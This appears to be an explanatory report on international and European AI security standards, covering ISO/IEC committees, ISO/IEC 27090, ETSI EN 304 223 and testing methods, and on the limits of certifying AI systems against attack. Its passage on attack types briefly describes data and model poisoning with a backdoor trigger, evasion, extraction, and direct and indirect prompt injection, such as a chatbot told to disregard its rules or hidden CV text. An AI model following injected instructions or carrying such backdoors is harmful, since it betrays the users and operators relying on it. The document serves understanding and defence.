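# Technical standards for AI security, and whether AI systems can be certified against attack

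## What do a standard, a certificate and an attack on an AI system mean?

Technical standards for AI security are published documents that describe how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems against people who try to deceive them, corrupt them or extract information from them. Experts from national standards organisations write these documents in international committees, which have worked on AI since 2018. A standard is often paired with certification, in which an independent body checks something against the standard and confirms in writing that it passed. Electrical goods, payment cards and medical devices all go through such checks. Certification is harder to arrange for AI systems because nobody yet knows how to build one that withstands every deliberate attack, so it is unclear what an independent body could honestly certify about their security.

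### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, set international standards. Their members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. Both organisations deal with computing, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, whose subcommittees draft the standards. SC 42 is the subcommittee for artificial intelligence. It first met in April 2018, and by November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), it had over 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations. Its partners include SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy.

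Europe has three standards organisations. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most subjects, and CENELEC covers electrotechnical ones. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and a good deal of computing. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from that committee, lists members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. These members must adopt every finished European standard, unaltered, as a national standard, whereas ISO and IEC members can choose whether to adopt an international standard nationally.

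The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) define a standard as a document that experts establish by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". A standard is binding only when a law or contract that refers to it makes it so.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) explain in their rules of procedure how a document becomes an international standard. Most of the votes in this process belong to a committee's "participating members", the national bodies that have committed to vote and contribute to the work.

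| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five (depending on the committee's size) must commit experts. |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | A working group of experts writes the text until it reaches consensus. |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks. The committee responds to every comment and may circulate further drafts. |
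| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks. Approval takes two thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. |
| Approval | Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) | National bodies vote for six weeks under the same thresholds. Technical changes are no longer possible. |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks. |

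A committee can skip some steps. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. There is also an optional preliminary stage for subjects too immature for a proposal. Outsiders can follow a draft's progress by the stage number in ISO's catalogue. In ISO's *Stage codes*, 30 is the committee stage and 40 is enquiry, so a project at 40.20 has just gone out for its 12-week vote.

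ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and add that it need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether consensus exists, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. The comment and voting periods after a proposal is accepted total 26 weeks at their default lengths, if no draft has to be circulated again. Most of the remaining time is spent writing, answering comments and preparing texts. The committee must decide within five years of publishing a first edition whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

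### Documents that oblige and documents that advise

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, some of which are only loosely called standards. A technical report is informative. It may describe the state of the art or the results of a survey, but ISO/IEC do not allow it to contain requirements or even recommendations. A technical specification may contain requirements. Committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they do not yet have enough support for a full standard, and competing technical specifications on the same subject may coexist. A publicly available specification is quicker to produce, is meant for an urgent need, and lasts at most six years. An International Standard is a full standard and the only one of these documents that must pass the enquiry vote.

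Whether anyone can certify against an International Standard depends on whether it contains requirements or only recommendations. ISO uses the label for test methods, codes of practice and guidelines as well as product standards. Drafters write a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should". ISO/IEC defines a requirement as stating criteria that someone can verify objectively and that allow no deviation by anyone who claims to conform. A recommendation suggests a suitable course of action without ruling out others, so an auditor cannot fail an organisation for doing something else, and a document made up only of recommendations gives the auditor no basis for a pass or fail decision.

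ISO 26000, on social responsibility, is the usual example of a standard that gives guidance only. When it appeared, ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) warned that the standard contains no requirements against which an auditor could certify an organisation, unlike ISO 9001, the quality management standard. ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is also guidance, with no requirements to certify against.

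Two ISO/IEC drafting rules prevent a committee from turning guidance into requirements simply by changing every "should" to "shall". The first allows only requirements that someone can verify, and forbids phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. The second excludes any requirement on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time. The first rule excludes "The system shall be adequately secure against attack" but allows "The provider shall run the following attacks and record how often each succeeds". A good result on those attacks would not show how well the system resists others.

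The second rule is that requirements should, where possible, describe performance rather than design. ISO/IEC give the example of a table. A design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set criteria for stability and strength that the table must meet when tested. For AI security, design requirements (filter the inputs, check the origin of the training data) are much easier to write, whereas performance requirements depend on a meaningful test. ISO/IEC acknowledge that specifying performance can lead to long and costly testing.

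### Certificates and who issues them

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The requirements can apply to a product, a process, a management system, a person or an organisation. The standard classifies assessments by who carries them out. If a company that sells face-recognition gates to airports checks its own gate and announces that it conforms, the assessment is first-party and the announcement is a self-declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the company hires an outside consultant to do the checking under its control. If an airport inspects the gate before buying it, the assessment is second-party. A third-party assessment requires a body that is independent of the seller and has no interest as a user.

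Certification belongs to this last group. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats the international definition, "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Attestation here means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. Testing is narrower. A laboratory might measure how often the gate admits the wrong person, while a certification body compares such results with the requirements, decides whether they are met, and issues the statement. The statement conveys assurance but, according to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

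Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has examined them and formally recognised that they work according to international standards. Since 1 January 2026 the international authority for accreditation has been the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which BIPM's *Global ACI* says took over from two older organisations. Accreditation is optional, and ISO notes that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO itself certifies nobody, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. A buyer can properly look for a certificate of conformity to a numbered standard, issued by a named certifier under a stated scheme. A scheme is the set of rules that fixes what assessors examine, which requirements apply and how the assessment proceeds.

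A management system certificate means that an auditor has found that an organisation has the policies, responsibilities and reviews that a standard requires. ISO 9001 is the standard for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A product certificate means that a defined version of a product met stated requirements at the time of evaluation. A management system certificate is not evidence that a particular AI model resists attack, because a well-run company may release a model that an attacker quickly defeats, and a careless one may happen to make a sturdy product.

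### The ways of attacking an AI system

Many attacks on AI systems are ordinary computer crime. Someone who steals an administrator's password and deletes a model has attacked an AI system, but CEN-CENELEC treat this as conventional cybersecurity and leave it to other standards. The attacks that need their own standards exploit how a system learns from data or responds to inputs.

Some attacks take place before the system is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns. For example, a spammer could open thousands of accounts and mark his own messages as legitimate, which teaches a mail filter to let them through. In model poisoning, the attacker targets a ready-made component. An attacker could publish a free image-recognition model that works normally unless a small yellow square appears in the picture. A company that builds its product on this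 model inherits the hidden fault.

Evasion happens after training and does not change the model. The attacker changes the input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by wearing glasses with a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition gate mistake him for an employee. CEN-CENELEC call such an input an adversarial example and define it as one with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition fits images well but is less suited to text, because an attacker can also fool a model by completely rewriting a sentence.

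In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to obtain secret information. The attacker may send a commercial model many queries and train a copy on the answers, which is called model extraction. An attacker may also target the training data, for example by inferring from a hospital model's unusual confidence about a patient that the patient's record was in the training set. CEN-CENELEC classes both as confidentiality attacks, along with the theft of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a language model.

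Prompt injection works on language models, which take in instructions and other text through the same channel. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the model, as when a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to disregard its rules and agree to a price of one dollar. It is indirect when the instructions are placed in material that the model will process later. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV, telling the screening software to rank it first. The recruiter who uploads the CV may never see the line.

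Some attacks fit more than one family. CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while in use, and its definition of indirect prompt injection includes instructions in retrieved documents, so a planted document with hidden instructions fits both. The overlap matters little to an engineer, who has to stop the attack either way, but a certifier has to know which test applies.

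### Attack and accident

All of these attacks involve an adversary, and this is what separates security from robustness in the everyday sense, the ability to cope with fog, a dirty lens or a misspelt word. CEN-CENELEC build the adversary into their definition: cybersecurity for AI systems means resilience against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". (Researchers also speak of "adversarial robustness", by which they mean resistance to attack, so the word needs care.)

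A low error rate on typical inputs is weak evidence that an AI system is secure against attack, however many inputs the tester tries. Suppose that a classifier misreads one road sign in a million under ordinary conditions. That figure is useful for judging the risk of accidents, because weather and dirt produce the bad case only by chance. An attacker searches for an input that the classifier misreads, and once he has found one he can use it every time.

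"Certifying AI security" here means certifying that an AI system resists deliberate attack. The system may itself do security work. For example, an impostor might use a mask or a printed photograph to fool the AI in a face-recognition gate, and a certificate that the gate withstands such attempts would count as certifying AI security. The term does not cover certificates for people. Certifiers can assess people as well as products, and some courses award qualifications in AI security, but such a qualification is evidence of what its holder knows and does not show whether any system resists attack.

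## What has SC 42 published, and how much of it concerns security?

SC 42 covers all of AI, from vocabulary to energy use, and security is a small part of its work. At a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 decided to create the committee, and ISO and IEC's management boards took up the proposal in November 2017. The committee first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, and the boards completed the formalities that May, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025). ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab of the United States has chaired the committee from the start.

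SC 42 leads JTC 1's own programme on AI and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects, such as medical software or banking, now involve AI. It has five working groups of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. Largely because of its advisory role, it also has six active joint working groups, in which its experts write documents with those of another committee. These cover testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and financial systems. An earlier joint group, on governance, finished its work in 2022. None of these groups specialises in security.

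### Growth in figures

The committee has grown quickly. The 2020 figures below come from an archived copy of ISO's committee page, and the 2023 figures come from Diab's *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2023). The 2025 figures come from the business plan, and the 2026 figures are a count of entries in ISO's catalogue.

| Date | Published | In development | Participating members | Observing members |
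|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| October 2023 | 20 | 39 | 37 | 23 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 | 49 | 26 |
| June 2026 | 43 | 49 | – | – |

The apparent fall from 61 projects to 49 is probably due to a difference in counting. SC 42 works on some preliminary items that are not in the catalogue, and it published too few documents between the two dates to explain the drop.

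The totals are also an imperfect measure of output. Each part of a series counts separately, so the six parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality count as six publications. SC 42 also agreed at its first meeting to take over an older JTC 1 group's programme on big data. Five of the six documents it had published by December 2020 belonged to that programme. The sixth, TR 24028, is an overview of trustworthiness in AI that partly concerns attacks.

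### What the documents are for

Sorted by purpose, the 43 published documents fall into roughly these groups. Some could go in more than one.

| Purpose | Published | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, concepts and computing methods | 6 | AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), framework for machine learning systems (ISO/IEC 23053) |
| Data, including big data | 13 | Data quality (ISO/IEC 5259 series), data life cycle (ISO/IEC 8183) |
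| Management, risk and governance | 5 | AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) |
| Trustworthiness | 10 | Bias (TR 24027), explainability (TS 6254), robustness of neural networks (24029 series) |
| Testing and quality | 4 | Quality model (ISO/IEC 25059), overview of testing (TS 42119-2) |
| Life cycle and applications | 5 | Life cycle processes (ISO/IEC 5338), use cases (TR 24030) |

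Data is the largest group. No title in the catalogue, published or in development, contains the word "security", "attack" or "adversarial".

None of the eight publications that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported in the year to September 2025 is about resisting an attacker. Two are on data quality, and there is one each on impact assessment, unwanted bias, explainability, environmental sustainability and the benefits of AI. The eighth, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems. These are reasonable subjects for a committee with such a broad remit, and they give a fair idea of its priorities.

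### The documents that bear on attack

A few of SC 42's documents concern attacks on AI systems, directly or indirectly. The table gives their type and stage in June 2026.

| Document | Subject | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | Technical report | Published |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Technical report | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks: formal methods | International Standard | Published |
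| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks: statistical methods | International Standard | Enquiry, voting closed (40.60) |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical specification | Published |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Technical specification | Approval, second draft (50.00) |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Technical specification | Preparatory (20.00) |
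| TS 42119-8 | Quality of text systems that use generative AI | Technical specification | Preparatory (20.00) |
| TS 25864 | Resilience assessment | Technical specification | Preparatory (20.00) |
| TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety and AI systems | Technical specification | Committee, comment period closed (30.60) |

TR 24028 is one of SC 42's earliest projects, approved in October 2018. It surveys threats to AI systems and possible countermeasures, along with subjects such as transparency and reliability. Because it is a technical report, it is useful for background but not for an audit.

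The 24029 series is closer to something an assessor could use. It concerns neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most current AI. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a network behaves as specified over a range of inputs. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which use samples to estimate whether it does.

Part 3 shows how much the series focuses on accidents. In the enquiry draft, ISO (2025) describes robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Most of the examples involve no attacker, such as a German speech recogniser that has to cope with a cheap microphone, background chatter or a speaker from Austria. The draft does mention attacks as one way to cause a drop in performance, and it ends with a two-sentence subclause on measuring adversarial robustness. The subclause suggests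 counting how often a network misclassifies inputs when someone alters them by up to a fixed amount, and it names a few techniques for finding the alterations. It uses the verb "can", which in ISO's drafting language expresses a possibility rather than a requirement.

Other passages of the draft do use "shall", including those on thresholds. The organisation has to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing, taking account of the task, the setting and good practice. If the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. An auditor could check whether the organisation met these requirements. But because each organisation sets its own threshold, two companies could assess identical networks for different uses and correctly reach opposite verdicts. A buyer comparing them would need to know the thresholds and the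 kinds of disturbance tested as well as the verdicts.

The 42119 series, on testing, dates from October 2024, when SC 42 grouped two existing projects under one number. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record the decision. Part 2 explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series on software testing, to AI. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025), it contains requirements as well as guidance and takes a risk-based approach, in which the tester chooses techniques to suit the system's risks. Part 3 covers verification (whether a system meets its specification) and validation (whether it suits its intended use).

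Part 7, on red teaming, is the project closest to the subject of attack. In red teaming, testers act as an adversary and try to make the system fail. The planned document will cover how to choose objectives and attack vectors (the routes an attacker might use to get in) and how to plan and conduct the exercise, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the Serbian standards institute. Its scope is limited to guidance. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025. In August 2026 it was still an approved work item, the first step after a proposal passes, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards institute.

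Part 8 applies to systems that answer written prompts with text, such as chatbots. ISO plans to include requirements in it and lists red teaming as one of its methods. Part 8 will build on part 7. SC 42's longer-term plans for the series include parts on machine learning systems with and without continuous learning, on testing tools and on benchmarks, but no further part specifically about attacks.

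Resilience and functional safety are less closely related to security. SC 42's vocabulary defines resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. An incident could be an attack or a power cut, so TS 25864 may turn out to cover attackers extensively or very little.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job, such as a sensor that stops a saw when a hand comes near. SC 42 has published a technical report on it, TR 5469, and TS 22440 will add requirements, guidance and worked examples. When SC 42 approved the report as a project in 2020, the planned subjects were AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The last could matter a good deal for security because it limits the damage from a successful attack, although it does not make the AI harder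 to fool. For example, if a simple mechanical limit prevents a robot arm from moving too fast, an attacker who fools the robot's AI still cannot make the arm exceed that limit.

A few other projects would help people deal with attacks, though attacks are not their subject. SC 42 is preparing standards on system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and on the data to include in incident reports (ISO/IEC 25870), both of which could help investigators. It is also drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI (TS 25568).

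None of the published documents sets a level of resistance to attack that an AI system must reach.

### The division of labour with SC 27

SC 42 has published little on security, largely because JTC 1 already had a committee for information security, SC 27, when it created SC 42. SC 27 is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on security threats to AI systems, and maintains ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which evaluators use to assess the security of IT products.

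The business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists the committee's partners and how it works with each. SC 42 has joint working groups on testing, functional safety and conformity assessment. It has an "Enhanced liaison" with SC 27 on security, cybersecurity and privacy protection for AI. In an ordinary liaison, committees can read each other's documents and exchange comments through representatives. ISO lists dozens of committees with such access to SC 42's documents. The plan does not define "enhanced", but SC 42's past resolutions give some idea of what the relationship involves. In April 2019 SC 42 asked its trustworthiness group to comment on an SC 27 study of AI and privacy. That October it set up a temporary group to collaborate with SC 27, and has renewed the group several times since. By April 2023 SC 42 described the group's purpose as supporting the enhanced liaison.

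A liaison and a joint group differ mainly in who owns the documents. SC 42 and its IEC partner write the functional safety documents in one joint group, and planned to put them to a joint ballot together with Europe's JTC 21. SC 42 has a liaison with SC 27, so each committee writes its own documents and can comment on the other's.

There is a sensible case for this arrangement. Security specialists are better placed to write about attackers than a committee that also has to deal with data quality and healthcare terminology, and rival threat catalogues from two committees would help nobody. But some subjects, most clearly red teaming, concern both committees. SC 42 is writing its red-teaming document, TS 42119-7, in a joint group with SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering. Software testers know a great deal about planning and documenting tests, and national bodies can send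 security experts to the group, but SC 27 has no formal role in the SC 42 document that is most plainly about attack.

The number of SC 42 publications is therefore a poor measure of progress on AI security. Between October 2023 and June 2026 the total more than doubled, from 20 to 43, but of the documents on robustness, testing and safety discussed above, only TS 42119-2 and TR 5469 were among the additions. Another volume on data quality would raise the total as much as a security standard would, and the total would not change if SC 27 finished a standard on defending AI models. Judging progress on security standards requires looking at individual documents from both SC 42 and SC 27.

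### A framework for certification schemes

Joint working group 6 has only one project, but the group matters to certification. SC 42 shares it with CASCO, the ISO committee that writes the general rules for conformity assessment. Their project, ISO/IEC 42007, is a framework for people who design certification schemes for AI systems.

The proposal, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC NP 25336* (2024), dates from June 2024, when certification of companies' AI management systems was already under way. It argued that the next step was to certify AI systems themselves as products. It said new schemes for doing so were already emerging, but no international guidance explained how to structure one. SC 42 agreed to form the joint group that October.

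The proposal came with an early draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024). It contains only guidance, which a scheme's owner would use to decide what to assess, against which requirements and by what methods. The owner can choose from a list of 25 properties, including accuracy, fairness, robustness and security, and the drafters expected most schemes to start with only a few. A scheme could therefore follow the framework and certify AI systems for accuracy and transparency without ever assessing whether they resist attack.

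The drafters also require that every property on the list can be expressed as requirements that an assessor can check. An annex has a table for this purpose, with columns for the usual controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but in the 2024 draft those columns are empty for all 25 properties, including security. Elsewhere the drafters suggest the Common Criteria as a possible source of security requirements and mention that similar standards for trustworthy AI might follow.

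Commenters disagreed about how much weight to give management systems. Some thought the strongest assurance would come from certifying both the product and the company behind it. Others argued that the focus should be the AI system itself, because a company sets its own objectives in a management system, and these may fall short of what outsiders would accept. This objection seems strong for security.

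The clause on vulnerabilities and updates was the least developed, consisting of a note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this". The drafters asked how much a developer could change a certified AI system to repair a flaw before the system needed a new assessment, and whether a certificate should last indefinitely unless the system became less secure or less robust. Any security scheme for AI will need to answer these questions, because developers update models often and a certificate that lapsed at every update would discourage them from fixing flaws.

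The group has since kept close to its schedule. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*, a committee draft went out in November 2025. That was about three weeks after the target date. The enquiry draft followed in August 2026. It is 24 pages long, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November as the deadline for comments from the German public. ISO still describes the document as a framework and guidance, so the finished version will not itself set security requirements for AI systems. Under the original timetable, ISO is due to publish it in July 2027.

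## Which standards say how to defend an AI system?

The main international standard on defending AI systems is ISO/IEC 27090, which SC 27 published on 14 October 2026 after four years of work. ETSI had already adopted a comparable European document, EN 304 223, in December 2025, which sets baseline security requirements. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a catalogue of attacks and is still drafting its main documents on defences. These documents cover similar threats but differ considerably in what they require anyone to do.

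### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 has a modest official scope. According to ISO/IEC (2026), the document "aims to provide information to organizations" about the consequences of security threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate those threats. It is meant for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page from a consultancy that follows this family of standards, lists the document's main parts.

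| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Application of information security |
| Clause 6 | Types of potential compromise to AI systems |
| Clause 7 | Mitigations, and how they interact with threats and with each other |
| Annex A | Which life cycle stages and assets each attack affects |
| Annex B | Conventional attacks in the form they take against AI |
| Annex C | Federated learning |

The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Others include membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs information about that data from the model's answers. Another is output injection, in which the model's output carries an attack into another system, for example as a malicious command that a web application runs.

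The standard gives each attack about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. For poisoning, the consultancy's example is a company that feeds false information to a competitor's AI system to damage it. A page is too short to cover such a heavily researched subject in depth, but the standard has a long bibliography for readers who need more.

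Clause 7 deals with interactions because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. One example is federated learning, the subject of Annex C, which several hospitals can use to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, part of a free guide to AI security, explains that such collaboration can reduce some risks by spreading the training data, but also gives attackers more points to attack and increases the threat of poisoning. An intruder at one hospital could corrupt the model that all of them use. In its *AI Security Overview*, OWASP AI Exchange reports contributing 70 pages to the standard, ISO/IEC 27090.

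### Why ISO/IEC 27090 cannot support a certificate

The standard's stated objective is "to identify recommended measures", according to ISO27001security. It contains no requirements, so an auditor could not, for example, fail a company for never checking its training data for suspicious records. The published version is still guidance, although its title no longer includes the word "guidance", as the final draft's did.

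ISO/IEC 27090 can still be useful in an audit. A company with a certified management system has to assess its risks, and an auditor could ask why the company had left out a threat that appears in the standard. The owner of a certification scheme could also turn some of the standard's recommendations into requirements. A certificate would then show that the scheme's requirements had been met, and its value would depend on how well the owner had chosen and worded them.

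*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the standard, as guidance, also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A company therefore cannot rely on having followed the standard as evidence that it meets either law.

### Criticism of its scope

In June 2026, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* criticised the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 as too narrow, arguing that it concentrated on deliberate attacks and gave too little attention to accidents, design flaws, insiders, and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. The critique also acknowledged that standardising anything in such a fast-changing field is extremely difficult. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends that security standards cover unintentional harms as well as attacks.

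The complaint about accidents seems weaker than the one about insiders. SC 42 already has several documents on robustness and functional safety, and a standard that covered every way AI can go wrong would be long and hard to use. But an employee who prepares training data is well placed to poison it, and does not have to get past any outward-facing defences.

The consultancy also comments on the emphasis on detecting attacks, because some controls work even when an attack goes unnoticed. For example, if an airport gate requires a badge as well as a face, an impostor who fools the camera still needs a badge to get through.

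Another criticism concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf. AgenticRail's *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090* argues that the final draft left out risks that arise when a system commits to a sequence of actions with real effects. AgenticRail describes its own remedy for each gap, so it has an interest in finding them. The subject still matters because prompt injection, which can make a chatbot write something false, can make an agent with access to a bank account send money to a stranger.

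### ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223 began as a UK government code of practice for AI cybersecurity. The government consulted the public on the code, and ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the result, according to slides by Scott Cadzow on ETSI's work. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and put a revised version through the approval procedure for European standards that autumn. The final text still refers to "the voluntary Code".

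ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases. The principles contain 72 provisions. 49 of them are mandatory because they contain a "shall", and the other 23 contain only a "should".

| Phase | Principles | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
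| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

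ETSI assigns the duties mainly to three groups: the developers who create or adapt a model, the operators who put it into use, and the data custodians who control the data. One company can belong to all three.

Many of the mandatory provisions are easy to audit because an auditor can establish fairly quickly whether the required items exist. Developers must release cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model components they share, so that recipients can check that nobody has altered the components. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and create and test a plan for dealing with incidents.

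The provisions on testing are looser. Developers must test every model they release "as part of a security assessment process", and operators must test a system before deploying it. ETSI does not specify which attacks to try or what result is acceptable, and it recommends but does not require independent testers.

Maintenance is the only phase in which the ETSI standard has more recommendations than requirements. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. It also only recommends that developers retest a system after a major update, so a company could conform to the standard while selling a model that differs substantially from the one it tested.

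The provision most relevant to certification, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. It sets no threshold and does not specify the attacker's capabilities. If an assessor took it literally, any system that someone could still defeat would fail. The assessor could instead read it as requiring a serious effort from the designers, and would then be judging their work more than the system's resistance. The second reading fits better with provision 5.1.3-4, in which ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even with controls in place.

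ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. The companion would need to specify attacks and acceptable results to make provision 5.1.2-2 testable. ETSI also has a guide, TR 104 128, with examples of how to implement the provisions.

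National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard, EN 304 223. Adoption does not make the standard law, and its entry in Estonia's national catalogue does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

### Data poisoning as an example

Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, EN 304 223 is free to read, and its provisions on data poisoning give a fair idea of how practical such advice is. Take a company whose spam filter learns partly from messages on public websites and partly from its users' corrections. ETSI would have it do the following:

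- Analyse the threats to the filter. This is mandatory, but the advice to include poisoning in the analysis is a recommendation.
- Check and clean the data, and do so again whenever it revises the model in response to users' feedback. This is mandatory.
- If outside customers or partners can reach the model through a programming interface, apply controls against attacks by that route. This is mandatory, and ETSI suggests limiting the rate of access so that an attacker cannot poison the model quickly.
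- Document where the public data came from, how the company obtained it and how the model uses it. This is mandatory. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time.
- Analyse the logs for signs of poisoning, and make sure that it can restore a known good version of the system. Both are recommendations.

ETSI requires this documentation because it expects that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If a researcher later reports that someone tampered with a website in March, the developer can look up whether it collected data from that site at the time.

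These steps are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them. But a company could follow every step and still have a poisoned filter, because ETSI does not specify how thoroughly the company must check the data or how much poisoned data the filter should tolerate.

Prompt injection gets much less attention. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but none of the 72 provisions names it. The general duty to withstand attacks presumably covers it, though that is little help to a company whose main product is a chatbot. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that standards state which requirements apply in which contexts and why, and that they reflect the technical characteristics of the systems they protect. Judged by those recommendations, EN 304 223 is a useful baseline but rather general.

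### How ETSI suggests testing a model

A more technical document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), describes methods of testing machine learning components. It is a 32-page technical report. Unlike ISO, ETSI allows recommendations in its technical reports, but this one contains no requirements.

The report covers three parts of testing, starting with how to produce test cases. Testers can alter existing inputs, compare two models' answers to the same input, or use known attacks. ETSI lists 19 attack techniques, of which 12 require full knowledge of the model and 7 require none. A tester with full knowledge can often calculate which small changes to an image would increase the model's error most, while a tester without it has to try changes and see how they affect the model's answers.

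The second part is deciding when to stop testing. Some measures track coverage, which is how much of a neural network the tests have activated, much as software testers track how much of a program's code they have run. The title of a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, included in ETSI's reference list, reports "limited correlation" between coverage and robustness, so high coverage may not mean much for security. Another measure, the Lipschitz constant, is an upper limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A low value is reassuring because a slight change to the input can then have only a slight effect on the output.

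The third part is deciding whether the model has passed a test. This is harder than with ordinary software because testers do not always know the correct answer in advance. They can instead check whether an expected relation holds between the model's answers to different inputs. For example, rotating an image of a stop sign slightly should not change the model's answer to a speed limit sign. If the answer does change, the tester has found a fault without needing a label for the image.

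In this report, a test case passes if it reveals no vulnerability, though another test might still reveal one. The report covers only individual components, not complete systems. The attacks it lists all work by altering inputs, and they don't include prompt injection, which matters most for language models.

### NIST's taxonomy, profile and overlays

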